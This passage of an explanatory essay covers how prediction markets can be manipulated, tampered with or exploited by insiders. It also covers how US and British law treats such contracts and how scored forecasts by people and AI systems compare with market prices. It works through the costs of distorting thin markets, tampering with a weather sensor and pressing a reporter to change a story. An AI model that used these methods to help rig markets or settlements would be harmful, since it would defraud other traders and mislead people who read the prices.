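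Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the estimate is imprecise, and the new markets were somewhat busier. When Rasooly and Rozzi compared only markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, 43% of the gap disappeared in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones.

### Why some pushes last

A large, sudden push is easy to recognize as a mistake or an attack, as when Bush's price fell by 44 points without any news. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by only five points, and the new prices still looked plausible. Traders without a firm view could treat the new price as information, and those who saw an error had little to gain by correcting it.

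Traders in the other field studies also had better ways to check the price. Bettors at a racetrack have seen many similar races and may broadly agree on the odds. In 2000 and 2004, traders could look at polls, and those in the Iowa markets could also compare two markets on the same vote. The Romney trader's case shows that a second price isn't enough if traders can't move money to the right exchange in time.

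The studies also differ in size. Eleven trades in Iowa are too few to rule out a small lasting effect, which can show up across 817 markets on Manifold. The two results are still compatible, since even on Manifold the effects of the trades faded faster in busier markets.

Rasooly and Rozzi think they may have understated the danger of manipulation, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the size of the bets. They also suspect, though nobody has tested it, that a manipulated price change of a given size would last longer in a very valuable market, where it would cost more to reverse and look more like the work of an insider.

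### When the market is the only source

A market on an obscure question would probably have few traders, little activity and no other forecast to compare it with. Prices on Manifold recovered least under these conditions, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded the smallest markets from their study.

Prices for rare disasters are even easier to distort. Suppose an epidemic has a 2% chance of happening, and the market maker holds 700 Yes contracts and 14.3 No, which gives the same product as in the earlier example. Pushing the price from 2% to 7% costs about $13. A trader who knows the true probability has to put up about $336 to push it back, for an expected profit of $6, or 1.8%. If the contract runs for a year and a bank pays 4%, that trader would earn more by leaving the money in the bank. The error would also be hard to detect afterward, because it adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score,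 even though readers see more than three times the true risk.

Subsidizing the market doesn't fully solve this. Reserves 100 times as large would raise the cost of the push to about $1,300 and the prize for undoing it to about $600, but a trader would need more than $33,000 to undo it. Publishing an independent forecast next to the price would help traders and readers notice a distorted price. The Metaculus comparison suggests that this helps, although about half of the distortion there remained after a week.

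## Traders who can change the outcome, insiders and forbidden bets

Traders who distort a price usually lose money on their contracts, but a trader who can change the event, or the record that settles the bet, can profit without misleading other traders.

### When a bet becomes a reason to act

Suppose someone holds N Yes contracts, and some action would raise the chance that they pay out from p to p′. If the action costs K, including the expected punishment, a holder who cares only about money will take it when

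N(p′ − p) > K.

The price of contracts matters to someone who buys them planning to tamper with the outcome, but not to someone who already holds them, because that money is already spent. The buyer gains most from tampering when the outcome looks unlikely and contracts are cheap. At 5 cents each, $1,000 buys 20,000 contracts. If tampering raises their chance of paying out from 5% to 85%, their expected value rises from $1,000 to $17,000, so the plan is worthwhile if tampering costs less than $16,000. At 50 cents each, the same $1,000 buys only 2,000 contracts, and raising the chance from 50% to 85% adds just $700 to their expected value.

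The plan also needs people willing to sell 20,000 contracts at about 5 cents. Thin markets seldom have them, so traders tend to have the least to gain from changing the event in the markets where prices are easiest to distort. The incentive can even be useful, since an employee who bets that a project will finish on time has a reason to work harder. But betting that it will be late gives them a reason to dawdle, and delaying a project is usually easier than speeding it up.

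In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint over suspected tampering with its temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket had been using the sensor to settle contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Such contracts are an easy target because a single warm reading can decide them. Heating a sensor by 4°C for ten minutes may raise the day's maximum by several degrees, but it raises the 24-hour average by less than 0.03°C. If contracts used the median of several stations, a cheat would have to tamper with more than half of them.

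Changing the record of an event is often easier than changing the event, and a trader can still try it after the event is over. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. A Polymarket contract on Iranian strikes that day did not count intercepted missiles. Fabian wrote that people who had bet on the outcome pressed him to say that only interceptor fragments had landed, and that some threatened to kill him when he didn't change the story.

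When a resolution rule relies on news reports, one reporter can decide who gets paid without having agreed to. Requiring two independent reports would help, but an obscure event or a battle may have only one witness who publishes anything.

Contracts on the price of Bitcoin a few minutes from now have a similar weakness. Suppose a contract pays out if Bitcoin is worth more in five minutes than it is now. If the price is $10 too low with seconds to go, someone with enough Yes contracts has a reason to buy Bitcoin until the price is high enough for the contracts to pay out, even if they lose money on the Bitcoin.

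A longer contract makes this opportunity rarer. If price changes in successive periods are independent and about equally large, the typical change grows with the square root of time. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so the typical change over a day is about 17 times the typical change over five minutes. The price is therefore about one-seventeenth as likely to finish within $10 of where it started. But a daily contract may have more money bet on it, which makes pushing the price worth more when it does finish that close.

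Settling on an average price also makes manipulation harder. If the contract averages 60 readings taken one second apart, a trader who wants to raise the result by $10 has to hold the price up by $10 for the whole minute or by $600 for one second.

### What insiders add and what they cost

Insiders can profit without changing the outcome because they already know the answer or much of it. Their trades move the price toward the truth, which is what readers want, but the people who trade with them lose money.

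Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled this cost for share dealers in 1985, and a simple version applies to event contracts. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a dealer offers to buy or sell one contract at a time. A fraction m of orders come from insiders who know the outcome, and everyone else buys or sells at random. A buy order arrives with probability (1 + m)/2 if the event is going to happen and (1 − m)/2 if it isn't. After a buy order, the dealer should estimate the event's chance at (1 + m)/2, and so has to charge at least that much for Yes. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay no more than (1 − m)/2.

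If 10% of orders come from insiders, these prices are 55 and 45 cents. If 40% do, they are 70 and 30. An ordinary customer who thinks the chance is 50% gives up 5 cents per contract in the first case and 20 in the second. As some of these customers leave, insiders make up more of the remaining orders and the gap between the two prices widens further. In the extreme case, only insiders are left, nobody will trade with them, and the price never reflects what they know.

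A bet on Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro suggests that readers may also learn less from insiders than this model implies. According to Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026), someone staked over $30,000 on Polymarket that Maduro would be out of office by the end of January. The bet came hours before US forces captured him, and it paid over $400,000. Twelve US senators wrote to the CFTC about it. In April, federal prosecutors charged a US Army soldier involved in the operation with using classified information to bet on it.

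The two sums imply that the bettor paid roughly 7 or 8 cents per contract on average. Anyone who checked the price during these purchases would still have thought that Maduro was very likely to stay. A careful insider wants the price to stay low, because a rising price makes the next contract more expensive. A jump to 90 cents would have been a far better forecast, but it might have warned Maduro's guards, since the target of a secret raid can see the same public price as everyone else.

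Nobody knows how common such trading is. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), searched Polymarket's records for signs of it, such as bets that were unusually large, well timed and concentrated on one side. The bets they flagged won about 70% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in abnormal profits. But profitability was one of the signs they looked for, so the high win rate is partly a product of the method. Some of the flagged traders must also have been merely skilled or lucky. The method is a reasonable way to choose which accounts to investigate, but it can't show how many of the traders were insiders.

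US law allows some trading on private information, such as a farmer's knowledge of their own crops. But the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and manipulation, which includes using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, as a soldier would by trading on a battle plan.

Exchanges also have to police their own members. The CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory in February 2026 after Kalshi had closed two inside-information cases, according to Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026). In one, an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had bet on MrBeast's videos. In the other, a candidate for governor of California had bet on his own race. The candidate not only had inside information but could also change the outcome by dropping out.

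Such cases depend on knowing who is behind an account. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), a new CFTC rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and its reporting system starts on January 29, 2027. The rule should make it easier to connect a suspicious bet to an employer. It will help less with trading on blockchain platforms outside the agency's supervision, where investigators may have only a wallet address to start with.

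An exchange can instead bar the most likely insiders from the start. In 2010, the CFTC approved contracts on a film's opening-weekend revenue under unusually thorough rules, described in its June 2026 proposal in the Federal Register (2026). Employees who compiled box-office figures could not trade. Studios that traded had to keep information from passing between departments. Anyone with a large position who controlled the film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Congress banned futures on box-office receipts a month later, so the contracts never traded.

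When only insiders know the answer, a perfectly enforced ban on their trading leaves a price with hardly any information in it. In the June proposal, the CFTC gives the location of a military attack as an example. Soldiers who know the location are barred from trading, and other people have little basis for a guess.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The US government came close to running a market on such subjects. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a scheme for betting on terrorism. A sample screen on the project's website had mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled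 the project the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

Hanson argued that the senators had mistaken a few illustrations for the market's purpose, which was to forecast broad trends such as political instability and economic growth. He added that the planned stakes were too small to pay for an attack, and that intelligence agencies already buy information from unsavory people. He later compared hundreds of press articles and found that the better-informed ones tended to be more favorable to the project. This is weak evidence that the project was a good idea, because people who study an unusual idea may be those who already like it.

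The point about stakes holds for tampering, because in the inequality above a low limit on N keeps the reward for violence far below its cost. Terrorists who wanted to profit from an attack could also make much more by betting against airline shares. But a low limit gives honest analysts little reason to do research.

Many people also feel strongly that it is wrong to profit from deaths, even if the bet does nothing to cause them, and small stakes don't answer this objection. The law applies this principle inconsistently. The CFTC approved catastrophe insurance futures in 1992, and Kalshi's contracts on COVID-19 cases were legal. Terrorism, assassination and war all result from people's decisions, so the case for treating bets on them differently is strongest where a bet might reward the decision or expose it in advance.

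Assassination fits the first concern best, since a single person can carry it out and a contract on a named person's death works like a bounty. War fits the second, since hardly any trader can start one but, as the Maduro bet suggests, many people may know that one is coming.

### US law in December 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the CFTC block contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful activity. The CFTC's 2011 rule seemed to ban them all, but the CFTC now says in the Federal Register that it always treated the rule as allowing it to review contracts one by one, because the statute says only that the agency "may" block them.

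The CFTC used the power to block election contracts in 2012 and again in 2023, when it argued that betting on a vote was gaming. A federal court rejected this argument in 2024, on the grounds that gaming means playing games and an election is not a game. The ruling let Kalshi offer election contracts that year, so its prices could be compared with the polls. The agency had meanwhile proposed a blanket ban on contracts in all five categories. It withdrew the proposal in February 2026, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026).

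Under the final rule of December 4, a contract "involves" one of the five activities only if an event within that activity determines who gets paid. The CFTC then weighs how useful the contract is for hedging and price discovery against the risks of unclear settlement, manipulation and leaked secrets. The rule doesn't ban any subject automatically, but EconoTimes reports that the agency expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. The agency has to start a review within ten days of listing, and if it issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay listed.

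The rule is much more lenient on sport, except for contracts on outcomes that are easier to tamper with. Contracts on the overall results of professional or college games are unlikely to fail under it. Contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights and single actions by particular players will fail, according to a letter from Kalshi's lawyer quoted in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). For example, one player can fake an injury much more easily than a team can secretly arrange to lose.

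Even Blanche Lincoln, the senator who wrote the law, has changed her view of sports betting. In 2010, she said that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose. In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, she cited the game's strong commercial value to advertisers, clothing sellers and hotels. She still wanted bans on contracts about specific terrorist acts, assassinations of named people and military operations.

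The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so the 2011 rule still applies. Courts disagree with the CFTC about what the 2011 rule means. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, read it as a complete ban on gaming contracts. In a Nevada case, the court held that Kalshi's sports contracts are sports bets and fall outside the law the CFTC enforces. In September it found that two Native American tribes were likely to win a case against Kalshi's sports contracts on their land. It sent the question of election contracts in Nevada back to a lower court.

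Kalshi's lawyer argues that the new rule makes the ruling on the old one irrelevant. That seems right about the supposed ban, but the new rule doesn't by itself undo the finding that a sports contract is just a bet. Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Until a higher court settles the matter, whether a contract on a football game is lawful may depend on where the trader lives.

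### Britain punishes the cheat

British law has no equivalent list of subjects. A bet on an election or a resignation is ordinary gambling under the Gambling Act 2005, and a firm needs a licence from the Gambling Commission to offer it. The Act makes cheating a crime, including interfering with an event on which people are betting. The Commission can cancel a bet that was substantially unfair.

Bets on the date of the 2024 general election tested this approach. The prime minister chose the date, and a small group of people knew it before the public did. In April 2025 the Commission charged 15 people, several of them linked to the Conservative Party, with cheating.

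The British approach keeps more questions open to betting but relies on catching people afterward, which is easier when a licensed bookmaker knows its customers' names. It also works better for small harms than for large ones, because cancelling a bet can undo an unfair win on an election date but can't undo a killing or make a military plan secret again.

### Which questions the American rules leave out

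In its June proposal, the CFTC explained its categories with pairs of examples. The final rule defines "involve" in much the same way, so the pairs are a useful guide to what a US exchange can list.

| Contract inside a restricted category | Category | Related contract outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia strikes Kyiv with missiles or drones this quarter | War | Oil closes above $120 a barrel |
| The Islamic State kills more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad | Terrorism | US airports introduce tighter security checks |
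| Maduro leaves office for any reason | Assassination | Maduro leaves through election defeat, resignation, removal under the constitution, a negotiated exit or natural death |
| Iran's uranium enrichment plants are still working on a given date | War | A plant is demolished under a diplomatic deal |
| A named person commits a murder | Unlawful activity | A court convicts a named person of fraud |

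Restricted contracts also include those on a Chinese attack on Taiwan and on a politically motivated cyberattack that cuts off New York's electricity for more than a day. Insurers, aid agencies and the people living in these places would have good reasons to want to know how likely these events are.

The related contracts are poor substitutes. Oil can reach $120 because of a hurricane or a production cut, and many wars barely affect its price. If a contract on a leader leaving office excludes killings, its price can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a leader has a 24% chance of leaving peacefully this year and a 6% chance of being killed. As a war approaches, these change to 14% and 30%. The chance that the leader will be gone rises from 30% to 44%, while the price of the permitted contract falls from 24 cents to 14.

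The rewritten contract doesn't remove the reward for murder either. If an assassin kills the leader, the contract settles as No, and someone who bought No at 76 cents collects a dollar. Paying everyone the last price before the death would remove most of that gain. Kalshi settled its contract on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, this way after air strikes killed him in February 2026. Traders who had expected a full dollar sued.

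The CFTC acknowledges that a ban can push trading to foreign platforms with less supervision, and counts this as a reason to allow a contract. Polymarket's 63 deadlines for a US strike on Iran show that people want to bet on war. Americans can see prices like these even if US exchanges are barred from offering the contracts, but the CFTC then has much less power to find out whether the traders are analysts, gamblers or officers who have seen the orders.

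## Scored public forecasts by people and by AI

The US rules on war and terrorism apply to bets, so anyone may still publish a probability that China will attack Taiwan. It becomes a scored forecast when somebody grades it against the outcome. Metaculus collects such forecasts from volunteers, and the company Good Judgment sells them to clients. The method needs a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe, and a formula that combines many people's answers into one.

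### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on r, and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

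Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. For someone who believes the probability is 70%, that equals 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so this forecaster would do best by claiming certainty.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it treats rare events differently from the Brier score. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but the 0.1% forecast's logarithmic score is worse by 3.3 bits.

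### Combining forecasts

Three forecasters put the chance that two countries will sign a treaty this year at 50%, 60% and 80%. Their mean is 63.3%. If the countries sign, the three forecasts have squared errors of 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.150, while the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.134. The mean forecast's squared error can never be higher than the forecasters' average, because the difference always equals the variance of their forecasts.

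If the third forecaster has the best record, the organizer might count that forecast twice. The weighted mean is then (50 + 60 + 2 × 80) / 4 = 67.5%. Many organizers then extremise this figure, or push it away from 50%. A common way is to raise the odds to a power. Here the odds are 0.675 / 0.325 = 2.08. Raising them to the power 1.5 gives 2.99, which is a probability of 75%.

Extremising helps when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two reports is only 70%, but squaring its odds gives 84%. If both people had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremising would push the forecast too high. Organizers therefore have to use past questions to choose the power. A wrong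 choice can worsen the score. If the countries don't sign, the extremised forecast of 75% scores 0.563, compared with 0.401 for the plain mean.

### Forecasts against market prices

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran the first large experiment comparing prediction markets with directly reported probabilities (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in order-book markets or to report probabilities, alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament.

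Market prices beat the simple mean of the reported probabilities in both seasons. But the team forecasts beat the market once Atanasov and colleagues gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest at the beginning of long questions, when a trader would have had to wait longest for a payout.

The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison left out the superforecasters, the top 2% of the thousands of people forecasting for the same university group, so the teams didn't win by having the most talented people.

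Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, got both kinds of forecast from the same people by requiring traders to state a probability each time they placed an order. When aggregated, these probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and the two together were significantly more accurate than prices alone. The prices therefore did not fully reflect what the traders knew, possibly because a trader who is short of money can report a belief in full but can't bet on it fully.

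The prediction market company Seer objects, in *An article shows a method over performing prediction market*, that this wasn't a real market. Participants received $250 for taking part but traded with play money, competing for a place on a leaderboard and an invitation to join a group of forecasters. Atanasov's 2017 experiment also ranked traders by their earnings in the game.

An older study suggests that the lack of real money matters less than it seems to. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a play-money exchange with a real-money one on 208 American football games in the 2003 season and found no significant difference in accuracy. They suggested that real money gives people more reason to look for information, while play money gives good forecasters more influence because traders can build up a large balance only by being right. Football is an easy test for play money, though,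 because fans study the game without being paid.

A more recent paper, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compared Polymarket, a real-money exchange, with Good Judgment's superforecasters on 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters had the better Brier score on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts. When every meeting counts equally, they scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better). The daily forecasts for a meeting all depend on one decision, so the real sample is 25 meetings. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which profits from the result. Still, both sides answered the same questions on the same days, and central-bank decisions attract a lot of money on Polymarket.

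Few other comparisons use matched questions like this. For his Asterisk article, Schwarz looked for a way to compare real-money markets with Manifold and Metaculus, but too few of their questions overlapped. A study by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. On average, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that the probabilities were systematically too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Because the questions differ between platforms, good calibration across all four doesn't show whether betting real money improves forecasts.

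In the matched comparisons, scored forecasts do better than markets when an organizer can identify skilled forecasters and adjust the average of their forecasts. Without those steps, a market does better than a plain poll, probably because it automatically gives more weight to confident and successful traders.

### Which market problems go away

A scored forecast needs no counterparty, so a question that interests only one person can still get an answer. It also ties up no money. In the earlier example of a five-year contract, a trader who put the chance at 0.2% had no reason to bet against a price of 17 cents, but a forecaster with the same belief can report it.

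Scoring doesn't reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because points, like winnings, are useless afterwards. A forecaster who cares only about their score should therefore always report 0%. A forecaster who wants to mislead readers also risks only points, while a trader has to risk money. Taking the median forecast or weighting forecasters by their past record limits how far one liar can distort the combined forecast, but neither helps much when only three people have answered.

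Somebody also has to decide how each question resolves. Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. Forecasters waste their effort when a question is annulled, but they lose no money, which may make disputes less bitter.

Forecasts about the distant future still take a long time to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well. This gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for later in the century, and accuracy on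 three-year questions may not predict accuracy on longer ones.

Grading forecasts too early can make good forecasters look bad. Suppose 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over time. After three years, about six will have happened and their questions will have resolved Yes, but none can resolve No until the ten years are up. Anyone who grades only the resolved questions after three years will find that events given a 20% chance happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this problem in Metaculus data on 2,018 events. Only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve. The remedy is to leave each question out until its scheduled date, even if the answer is already known.

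### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Forecasters competing for a single prize have a reason to misreport their beliefs even under a proper scoring rule, because they want the best score instead of a good expected score. The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as skilled, so taking risks improves a forecaster's chance of winning.

Suppose a contest has 20 questions and so many entrants that winning will take an average Brier score of 0.10 or lower. One contestant correctly believes that each event has an independent 70% chance of happening. If they report 70% every time, they reach that score only if all 20 events happen, a 0.08% chance. If they report 100% every time, they reach it if at least 18 happen, a 3.5% chance. Exaggerating therefore makes them about 44 times as likely to win, although it worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

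Luck matters less in longer contests. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters had 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked entrants by total score instead of average score so that nobody could win with a few lucky forecasts. An organizer can also divide the prize money according to scores.

Another solution keeps the single prize but draws the winner by lottery. If there are n contestants, each one's chance of winning could be

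(1 + the others' average Brier score − their own score) / n.

These chances add up to one, and each contestant maximizes their own by reporting honestly. But skill barely improves the chance of winning. With 100 contestants, someone who scores 0.15 when the others average 0.21 has a 1.06% chance, compared with 1% for an average contestant. Few people would do hours of research for that. An organizer with a small budget has to choose between rewarding skill strongly and rewarding honest reporting.

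### Can reputation replace money?

The budgets are small. The Metaculus Cup that began in August 2026 runs for four months and offers $5,000 in total (Metaculus, 2026). The main reward is a reputation for accuracy, which takes a long time to earn. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the better of two forecasters has a Brier score 0.01 lower on average, and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.15 / √n. The real difference reaches twice the standard error after 900 questions, which would take volunteers 18 years at 50 questions a year.

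The writer Richard Hanania doubts that reputation attracts the best people. He compares the top performers on Metaculus to the best player in a recreational softball league, and expects the world's best forecasters to be running hedge funds. He proposes combining money with prestige in something like Metaculus with real stakes and a heavy subsidy. His point about talent is plausible, but the central-bank comparison is some evidence against it. Hedge funds have plenty of reason to forecast interest rates correctly, yet superforecasters still did better than Polymarket's prices.

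However, accurate forecasts can go unused. In Asterisk, Schwarz writes that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions, though he himself learned about COVID-19 from the site in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. Forecasts from real-money markets are ignored too. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of a US strike on Iran's nuclear program when markets gave it a 58% chance that week and American bombers were already on their way.

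Schwarz's explanation is that people who follow world events also want history, a narrative and the chance to ask further questions, which a bare probability doesn't give them. He also thinks social and political obstacles often limit good decisions more than a lack of information does. If he is right, paying forecasters more would not by itself get people to listen to them.

### How good AI forecasters are now

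An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that guides its research. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters out irrelevant or old results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability.

These systems have improved quickly. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time on yes-or-no questions from a live tournament, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best models of 2024 had a Brier score of about 0.122 even when given the crowd's forecast, while superforecasters scored 0.096. About a year later, the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and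 0.081 for superforecasters. The questions and methods had changed, so only the gap between models and superforecasters at each date means much.

In July 2026 the Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark uses questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a fourth forecasting platform. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions. The test comparing overall accuracy gave p = 0.41 for Cassi, which is compatible with equal skill. The superforecasters' score is based on the median of their forecasts, which is normally more accurate than a typical member's forecast and therefore harder to match.

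Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters made them largely alone and updated them little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Institute adjusts for the difference in questions but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome.

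Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, for a new comparison each season. It combines their forecasts into one, does the same for about ten of the best bots, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. To calculate the score, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the Pros gave to it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. The results come from Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, the spring report and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

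| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap in the summer is far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). The Pros still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot, but nine had done so in the spring.

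Adding more bots makes the combined forecast worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. The average improves only if the organizer knows which forecasters to leave out, as is also the case with human forecasts.

AI systems also do well against people in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led Metaculus's summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but the leaderboard is public.

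Reports of trading profits are less informative than scored forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports two founders' claims, one that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and the other of beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. The first result would mean doubling the money about every two weeks. Profits like that could come from trading quickly on small errors in sports or cryptocurrency prices, which takes skill but provides little information about wars or epidemics. Founders whose AIs lost money also have less reason to mention it at a conference.

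### Skill or copying?

An AI can score well on questions that also have a prediction market by repeating the market's price. ForecastBench makes this easy by giving forecasters a price for each such question from ten days before their answers are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would achieve. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √score), after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives 50. These were the results in August 2026 on questions taken from markets and forecasting sites:

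| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models therefore had almost no skill of their own on these questions, and when they were given the market price, their forecasts scored worse than the price itself. These baselines are simple set-ups that include older models and lack the research tools of systems like Cassi's, so their results show how poor an AI forecast can be when nobody has worked to improve it.

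Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly beat the price.

Dominus argues that these two deserve the easier test, because other people had singled them out in advance. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but the argument is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled out its system for its high scores on largely the same questions. The superforecasters also did better than the market price on 57 questions, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with 0.100 for the price on the day their forecasts were due. They had seen an earlier price, so this shows that good forecasters can improve on a price,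 but not that they can do without one.

Dominus points out that two good forecasts of the same event should be similar, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. Using the price is sensible, but it limits what an AI can add. In a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions, described by Good Judgment, an AI system only matched the market and referred to market-based trackers in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates.

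Metaculus's tournaments are better evidence of independent skill, because the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The bots can still find a Polymarket price when one exists, but copying prices would probably not have been enough to match a team of professionals across nearly a hundred questions on subjects from space to law.

### What cheap forecasts do for thin markets

Alexander argues for AI forecasting in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and markets cover only a small number of questions of general interest. An AI will answer any question immediately, including one about a small town's library.

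Cheap research also makes markets cheaper to subsidize. In the earlier example, a sponsor had to risk about $18,000 through an automated market maker to pay for $5,000 of research. If an AI could do the same research for $5, the sponsor would need to risk only about $18. But a sponsor who can buy the forecast directly for $5 has little reason to run a market, except to let competing systems correct each other. That works only if the systems make different mistakes, and they may not if they are built on the same language model and read the same news.

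The evidence is also weakest for the questions that markets neglect. ForecastBench takes its market questions from platforms where people had already chosen to forecast them, and half of these questions have prices within five percentage points of zero or 100%. The questions in Metaculus's tournaments resolve within a few months. An AI forecasting an obscure question finds no market price and perhaps no news coverage. Forecasts on distant questions can't be graded for years, so although an AI needs no payment to wait, it gets feedback no faster than a person does.

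AI forecasters have also done badly on some unusual questions. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they were significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The Institute is now testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where it can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. AI forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year. Alexander lists this among the forecasts that were too low.

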